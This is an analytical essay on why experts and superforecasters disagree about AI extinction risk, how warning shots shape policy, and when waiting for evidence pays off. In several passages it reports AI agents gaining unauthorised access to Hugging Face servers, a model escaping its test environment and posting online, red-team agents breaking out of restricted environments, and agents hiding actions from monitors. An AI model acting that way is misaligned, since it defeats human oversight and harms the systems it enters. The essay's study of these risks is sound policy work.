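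In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments. FRI ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI as the only subject, partly to test that explanation.

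### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, debated online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

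| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts moved closer almost entirely because six worried participants lowered theirs, and the debate caused little of this change. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

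When FRI asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched the arguments the other side had given, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

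FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the experiment can't show how easily a typical expert would change their mind. Scholars who join adversarial collaborations in other fields sometimes do. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the worried side relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to, while the historical record favours the sceptics by default. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but still counted the outcome against the worried side, because a long argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records isn't good enough. That objection has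 some merit, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well their skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

### What would change their minds

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 events that might shift their forecasts, and FRI turned the most promising into questions, nearly all to be settled by 2030. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

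Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on one pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, who is worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI combined these estimates into 22%. Given those odds, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an average of about one percentage point, or 5%.

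The table shows that an alarming result would drive Yael and Blake further apart. They are expected to agree more only because testers are more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. Blake is less responsive than most sceptics, though. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but thought the finding had only a 1% chance.

The sceptics may expect small changes because a very low forecast on any question leaves little room for expected movement, not because they are stubborn. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. FRI also asked about each event separately, and several surprises together might move people much further, just as repeated successes eventually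 persuaded Ben in the Go example.

Some commonly proposed signs would hardly matter. For example, if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, the median forecast in each group would not change, although faster growth is the kind of sign Christiano expected. Growth above 15% in a single year would worry both groups more but also widen the gap between them.

Success in mathematics would also change little. FRI asked whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, which the sceptics thought more likely (20%) than the worried participants did (10%). The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so success would leave them slightly less worried. Even if OpenAI's 2026 proofs meet the question's conditions, they would resolve a question that neither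 side thought very important.

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether its own peers had changed their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the worried group's was about five safety researchers, including Christiano. If at least three of those five halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, and the sceptics' wouldn't change. FRI thinks its participants would mainly infer that their peers had learned something new, much as the students in the smoke-filled room took other people's calm as information about the smoke. This is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it can delay agreement if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first.

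### The events forecasters would find most informative

In a second project, FRI looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight skilled forecasters rate them. They also compared some of the questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites.

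Each score below measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. A score of 100% would mean the forecaster expects to learn as much as they would from being told whether AI causes extinction. An event scores high if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

| Question | Where it came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.3% |
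| AI systems take basic freedoms from many people in a country, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a long-running bet | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Forecasting site | 0.14% |

The second question covers events such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Among questions settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio means little because there were only eight raters, and they were fairly sceptical about AI risk. Still, these forecasters expected to learn strikingly little from machines matching human intelligence, which many people would consider the most obvious sign.

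The top two questions describe serious harm. If doubters need to see mass deaths and a failed response before they are convinced, clear evidence may come after the point of no return, or too soon before it for any institution to respond. Tests of AI's abilities come earlier, but most persuade doubters less. METR's question about self-copying is a useful exception, because testers could answer it before anyone was hurt and most participants on both sides said the answer would matter to them.

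The Hugging Face breach showed how hard even that question could be to settle. The agents acquired access to another company's servers without permission, but OpenAI's staff stopped them within about a day of deciding to. Someone who already feared AI could see two-thirds of the danger in this, while a sceptic could point to the missing third. Agreeing on a precise question in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, now lets anyone forecast extinction alongside four of FRI's most informative questions, so the forecasts can be compared as those questions are resolved.

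### The Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried something similar in November 2021, looking for an event about which their views of AI led them to different predictions. They had trouble finding one about takeoff. Yudkowsky named some predictions that fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until right before the end.

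Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records Christiano's forecast that an AI had less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament were even more doubtful, with the experts expecting the first gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

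In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Neither company's model solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had been more confident about this part of his forecast, giving AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

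Experts were wrong by five years about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and superforecasters by ten. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's model, also underestimated AI's progress. He says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that in 2021 he forecast that AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard mathematics test, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that experts tend to think an achievement is far off until shortly before it happens. But this is only one achievement, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that failed badly.

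Christiano had written in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because success would suggest that progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily making models larger. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he said a gold medal would reveal little about his central claim, that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine.

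The medal was also weak evidence about whose view of AI was better. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this change was far too large, and Christiano largely agreed. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, and both had considered a gold medal unlikely. When a prediction market on the question resolved in 2025, one reader admitted losing track of the deeper disagreement behind the bet.

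Observers then disagreed about how impressive the medal was. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had done. The contest therefore contained almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, where new ability would have shown. The forum user thebayesian (2025), in *thebayesian's Shortform*, also thought the problems were unusually easy and was unimpressed by Google's result, but was surprised that OpenAI had succeeded with an ordinary reasoning model. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called a gold medal "immensely impressive" but no sign that AI was about to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

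People could therefore dispute what the medal showed, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had resisted professional mathematicians for decades. Litt had no forecast to retract, because he had allowed that the obstacles to AI research might fall soon. But anyone who dismissed the medal because contest problems are short now needs another reason for doubt. Doubters can always find one, though this gets harder if each new reason must still hold after the next result.

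### Agreement about progress but not about danger

More evidence of AI's abilities may not settle the argument about its danger, because many sceptics already expect those abilities. In FRI's debate, the sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of intellectual work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

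The two groups even had similar views of the danger over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes at 30%, and the worried participants put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do such damage, or that a long list of tasks would still require people, and better scores on mathematics tests have no bearing on either belief.

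Surveys of AI researchers also suggest that forecasts of AI progress can change a lot while estimates of its danger stay the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey, which preceded the release of ChatGPT. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both surveys. Both were done well before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the pattern may have changed since.

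A median also doesn't show how widely answers vary. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Dates also depend on wording. The same researchers gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two sound nearly equivalent. Anyone who compared the first date from one survey with the second date from another could mistake the difference between the questions for a change in researchers' views.

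*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, recommends asking experts both how likely they think an outcome is and how strong the evidence is for and against it. Two people may both say 5%, one after years of study and the other because it seems a suitably small number. A new result could change the second person's estimate much more. If surveys recorded the strength of the evidence, they could show opinion becoming better informed even when the median stayed at 5%.

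The public alarm of 2026 is harder to interpret than a survey, because nobody chose the people involved to represent their field. Prominent people backed the warning about an intelligence explosion, but two of them, Hinton and Bengio, had been warning about AI since 2023, and Christiano has worked on AI safety for much longer. Their growing urgency is evidence that informed people find recent progress worrying, but it is weaker evidence that doubters have changed their minds, which they would need to do for the evidence to count as clear.

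Some prominent doubters have not changed their views. In May 2026, Marcus was still calling the panic misplaced, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. A skilful proof or successful cyber attack by a language model doesn't directly refute LeCun, because a system can be useful and dangerous without being intelligent in the way he means. *Why They Disagree* sorts disputes about AI risk into those over definitions, facts, causes and values, and better tests can settle only some of these.

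People may be able to agree on precautions without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Several of FRI's sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one said they considered even a 1% risk high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. If METR found that AI could copy itself and resist being switched off, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would reach 1%. The worried participants would still be at around 25%, but the two groups might by then support many of the same safeguards.

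## What institutions did when warnings came

Safeguards that both sides support still need an institution to adopt them. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that governments would probably fail to adopt safeguards even after a dramatic warning about AI, because they had failed to do so after Covid.

Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious in order to study them. Early in 2021, he suggested that people who wanted governments to handle AI well should practise on this problem, which he thought was far easier. Few researchers did the riskiest work, public bodies often paid for it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and its danger is harder to picture. When he wrote, nobody was close to a global ban on gain-of-function research, and he saw little reason to expect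 a stronger response to a warning shot from AI.

Readers disagreed about how much one case can prove. One reader had found British pandemic policy easy to influence during the same period. Another pointed out that governments fixed the year-2000 computer bug and track asteroids without waiting for a disaster. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government has.

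Covid is also a weaker test than it looks. Nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, so opponents of a ban could deny that it was a warning about laboratories. The United States has restricted this research on much less evidence. In October 2014 it paused funding for some experiments after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and influenza samples, although nobody died. It lifted the pause three years later, then ordered a new one in May 2025. American officials were able to act on a small warning, but they didn't keep the policy in place or persuade the rest of the world to follow.

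In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any AI disaster that people survive to come from a fairly weak system, though they don't rule out a clear warning. Companies could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say that the real danger was bad users and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

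They do allow that a small disaster could produce a drastic response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in several governments had prepared for it. This is a good reason to prepare, though it also implies that warning shots can change a great deal.

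Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and they redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model without knowing what went wrong inside it. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach went further, because METR used the agents' written reasoning to work out what they had been trying to do. But written reasoning is closer to testimony than to an inspection of the model's internals.

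### When uncertain evidence was enough

Grace gives recombinant DNA and the ozone layer as examples of concern that grew without an alarm, and both led to rules. Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists move genes between species, and in September 1973 a group of them warned publicly that the results might be hazardous. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976, less than three years after the public warning, though nobody had been hurt. It later relaxed them as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

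This was probably an unusually easy case. The people who gave the warning were also the ones who had to stop, most of them depended on public grants, and a short delay did them little harm. The guidelines didn't formally bind private companies, but this hardly mattered at the time.

Action to protect the ozone layer took much longer because an industry opposed it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the evidence was still theoretical. Manufacturers resisted wider limits until after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, before scientists had announced the measurements that firmly tied CFCs to the hole, governments signed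 the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989.

When scientists discovered the ozone hole, the UN's environment programme had already brought governments together and drafted a framework treaty. The chemical company DuPont came to support a phase-out of CFCs when it expected to sell substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell in place of more capable AI.

Nuclear accidents show how much existing institutions matter. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no treaty, but American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, operators around the world copied the institute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which both sides in the Cold War already trusted, drafted two treaties within five months, but these covered only notification and help after an accident.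 A binding treaty on reactor safety did not take effect until 1996.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often warnings succeed, because people remember them for what happened afterwards. But they do show that governments have sometimes acted on disputed evidence.

### What turns an incident into a policy

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is a LessWrong post about predicting which incidents will lead to action. According to the post, a successful warning shot must be likely to happen, come early enough, and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must also blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

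A pandemic created with AI would be vivid and sudden, but investigators might never learn that AI was involved, and governments might respond by demanding more AI for vaccine research. An attack on a power grid or water supply would be easier to attribute. But people have heard about such attacks for years, so one might not surprise them, and they might ask for AI to defend the grid.

By these criteria, the Hugging Face breach was a moderately good warning shot. It was sudden, it surprised officials, and OpenAI itself said its models were responsible. But no service that the public relies on failed, so the breach was much less vivid than the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages across the American Southeast. Officials also directed most of their anger at OpenAI's carelessness, a fault that companies can correct while continuing to build stronger models.

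The post sets a high standard for success because it favours an immediate halt to more capable general AI. Someone who thinks audits and incident reports would reduce the risk will count more responses as successes. Past AI incidents have mostly produced narrow rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) cites as examples a law on the use of AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves.

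The breach drew a much stronger response than several similar earlier incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists some of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of several attacks. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from its test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. None of these incidents led to much action in Washington.

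The essay suggests that institutions responded differently because the incidents were presented differently. OpenAI announced the July breach as a serious event, while the Mythos escape appeared deep in a 244-page document and small security firms reported the Mexican theft. This is plausible, but the essay also acknowledges that OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made the breach more serious. Officials may also have responded because earlier incidents had prepared them to, just as several successes could persuade a doubter who was not persuaded by one.

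A formal rule could make an institution's response depend less on how well someone presents the warning. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that organisations still define an AI incident differently, but that rules in other industries offer templates. European financial regulations, for example, require firms to add up computer failures that share a cause. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have treated the three signs its staff saw between May and July as one growing problem.

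### What companies did after July

OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of recognising the problem. On 18 August, four weeks after discovering its role in the breach, it announced a wider slowdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

In September, after the first round of repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October,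 11 days after the pause began.

The pause lasted only eleven days, but it let OpenAI find weaknesses it hadn't known about. Outsiders can't be sure how many remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw in the safeguards it uses for its products, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, of which the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious case.

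A company can pause this quickly because it controls its own computers. It can also resume whenever it likes, and its rivals don't have to pause.

### What governments did

In June 2026, before the breach at Hugging Face, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the newest AI models before release, apparently because tests had shown their cyber abilities. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, the leaders of a House subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records.

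Congress was slower to act. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in mid-September that members had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee. The controls are supposed to prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, as happened in July.

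The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists no level of danger at which a company would have to stop. The law firm judged that the White House had moved towards lighter regulation even as concern about safety was rising. Trump and the executives supported a rapid expansion of data centres on the same occasion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

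The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several of the companies, and on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's reported charter includes studying whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. That would be a modest rule, and the Force is only required to consider it.

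State legislatures acted before any breach occurred. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Since October

The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, though a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

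The larger change came from the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The poll result shows that politicians can now gain votes by opposing the industry, but not that most of these voters fear losing control of AI, because the question combined AI with data centres and many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

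*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties have formed a House caucus that will assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that House Democrats have asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

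A binding federal law may take years. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. According to National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. State laws will probably set the standard until then, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

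### How long the responses took

By the test set out at the beginning, evidence comes in time only if lead time exceeds response time. The historical cases give a rough idea of how long different kinds of response take.

| Response | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Discovery of its role, July 2026 | Announcement, August 2026 | 4 weeks |
| White House accord | Disclosure of the breach, July 2026 | Signing, September 2026 | 10 weeks |
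| The accord's minimum standards | Disclosure of the breach, July 2026 | Deadline, January 2027 | 6 months |
| Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | In force, October 1986 | 6 months |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Public warning, September 1973 | Guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years 9 months |
| WHO pandemic treaty | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | Adoption, May 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
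| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | In force, January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |

In the worked example, the lead time is 22.6 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Only the responses that took six months or less would be finished within it. At the slowest pace in the example, the lead time is 39.5 months. The recombinant DNA guidelines would then also be in time, but the pandemic treaty would be about six weeks late.

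The fastest responses in the table are also the least complete. Response time should be counted until the measures work, and OpenAI had to pause again in September because its earlier repairs had left a way out. The accord was ready in ten weeks because its signatories didn't have to agree on penalties. Under the Chernobyl treaty, countries agreed to report accidents, which is much easier than giving up a profitable technology.

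The five-year figure for the European Union exaggerates how slowly it reacted. Its original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers settled most of those rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The EU's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release and less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. A legislature that started writing such a law only after the breach would have had no rules to enforce for years.

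### Promises that depend on evidence

Institutions can respond faster if they decide what to do before the evidence arrives. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described promises of this kind as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a named ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't get that help and that thieves couldn't steal the model.

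If-then commitments may offer a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. Nobody has to accept a burdensome restriction until a test shows that it is needed, and people who disagree about the danger can agree on the condition. But the commitment helps only if the test detects a dangerous ability in time and the developer keeps its word.

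Anthropic's safety policy shows how a commitment to pause can fail. The first version, in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company's models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company has a serious argument that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, though this was equally true in 2023. People can easily agree to act on a condition that seems remote, because they don't expect to have to act soon, and they may abandon the promise when the condition gets close.

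The objection about competitors is much weaker if the same rule binds everyone. Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill that would bind the largest developers to the same rule. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

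This is an if-then commitment with a very high threshold. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale. The government wouldn't need to wait for the damage, but it would have to convince a judge that the damage was foreseeable and near, which informed people tend to dispute. The bill would also override some state laws, so if the threshold proved too high, states would have less power to act sooner.

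### What waiting has to achieve

Whether it makes sense to wait for evidence depends on how likely it is to arrive in time and lead to action. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area whose value was uncertain. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but they can't restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information is on its way, even someone who doesn't mind risk should require a larger expected benefit before making the irreversible choice, because being able to decide later is itself valuable.

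Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning. Losing control of a superhuman system would be as final as flooding the valley, but a law can also be hard to undo once companies and officials have built their work around it. We can use a calculation to compare the two.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a loss of 100 units unless people act. Acting now costs 2, and acting later, after clear evidence, costs 4 because the response has to be more abrupt. Either action removes the danger completely. Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, the evidence arrives and people act on it in time. The expected cost of waiting is then

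0.1 × [4*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 10 − 9.6*q*.

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if 10 − 9.6*q* is less than 2, so *q* must exceed 8/9.6, or about 83%.

This assumes that nobody acts on a false alarm. Suppose instead that, if AI is safe, there is a 20% chance that misleading evidence will lead people to act and lose the 4 units. The expected loss from waiting then rises by 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.72, and *q* must exceed 8.72/9.6, or about 91%.

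The answer depends heavily on the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves out false alarms unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption changed | Waiting is cheaper if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| A 20% chance of a false alarm | 91% |
| The probability of danger is 5% | 63% |
| The probability of danger is 20% | 94% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 98% |
| Acting now costs 5 | 52% |
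| Acting later costs 10 | 89% |
| Acting later costs 20 | Waiting is never cheaper |
| Either action has only a 50% chance of working | 65% |

With the original figures, people who put the danger at 2% or less should wait even if they expect no warning. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate put it at 0.12%, well below that level. But the loss of 100 units is as much a guess as the probability. If the same sceptic put the loss at 10,000 units, to include all future generations, they would again need to think the chance of a warning was above 83% to justify waiting.

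The case for acting early depends on how much a measure costs. A temporary ban on training stronger models might cost far more than 2 if AI would otherwise have produced new medicines. The case also depends on whether the measure can be reversed, as Arrow and Fisher's argument implies. Suppose people could lift a restriction early if AI turned out to be safe, and so save half of its cost. Acting now would then cost 1.1 on average, and *q* would have to exceed 93% to justify waiting. The recombinant DNA guidelines were reversible in this way. If a restriction is likely to outlast its purpose, it costs more and the case for waiting is stronger.

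### How high the chance might be

Waiting can succeed only if signs appear early enough, doubters agree on what they mean, and institutions act before it is too late. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all three is 73%. Raising that to 83% would require a chance of about 94% at each step.

Nobody can measure these chances, but the record of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they are so high. The signs of cyber danger came early, and OpenAI acted within weeks, but the federal government's main response after four months was an agreement that it can't enforce. But the breach was a recoverable accident, and a more serious one might produce a stronger response, as Chernobyl produced a stronger response than Three Mile Island.

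Frequent alarms could reduce the chance further. The LessWrong post *The AI Safety community* raises the problem that people who call for action after every minor incident may lose their audience before a major one. In the calculation, a false alarm uses up only the 4 units that people spend on it. If it also makes them ignore the next alarm, it lowers *q*, and each drop of ten percentage points adds another 0.96 to the loss from waiting.

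Preparation raises *q*, the chance of timely evidence and action, without committing anyone to a restriction. If *q* is 60%, the expected loss from waiting is 4.24 units. If spending 0.5 units on auditors, incident reports and draft laws raised *q* to 90%, the expected loss from waiting, including that spending, would fall to 1.86, slightly less than the 2 units for acting now. With the 20% chance of a false alarm, it would be 2.58, and the loss from acting now would again be lower.
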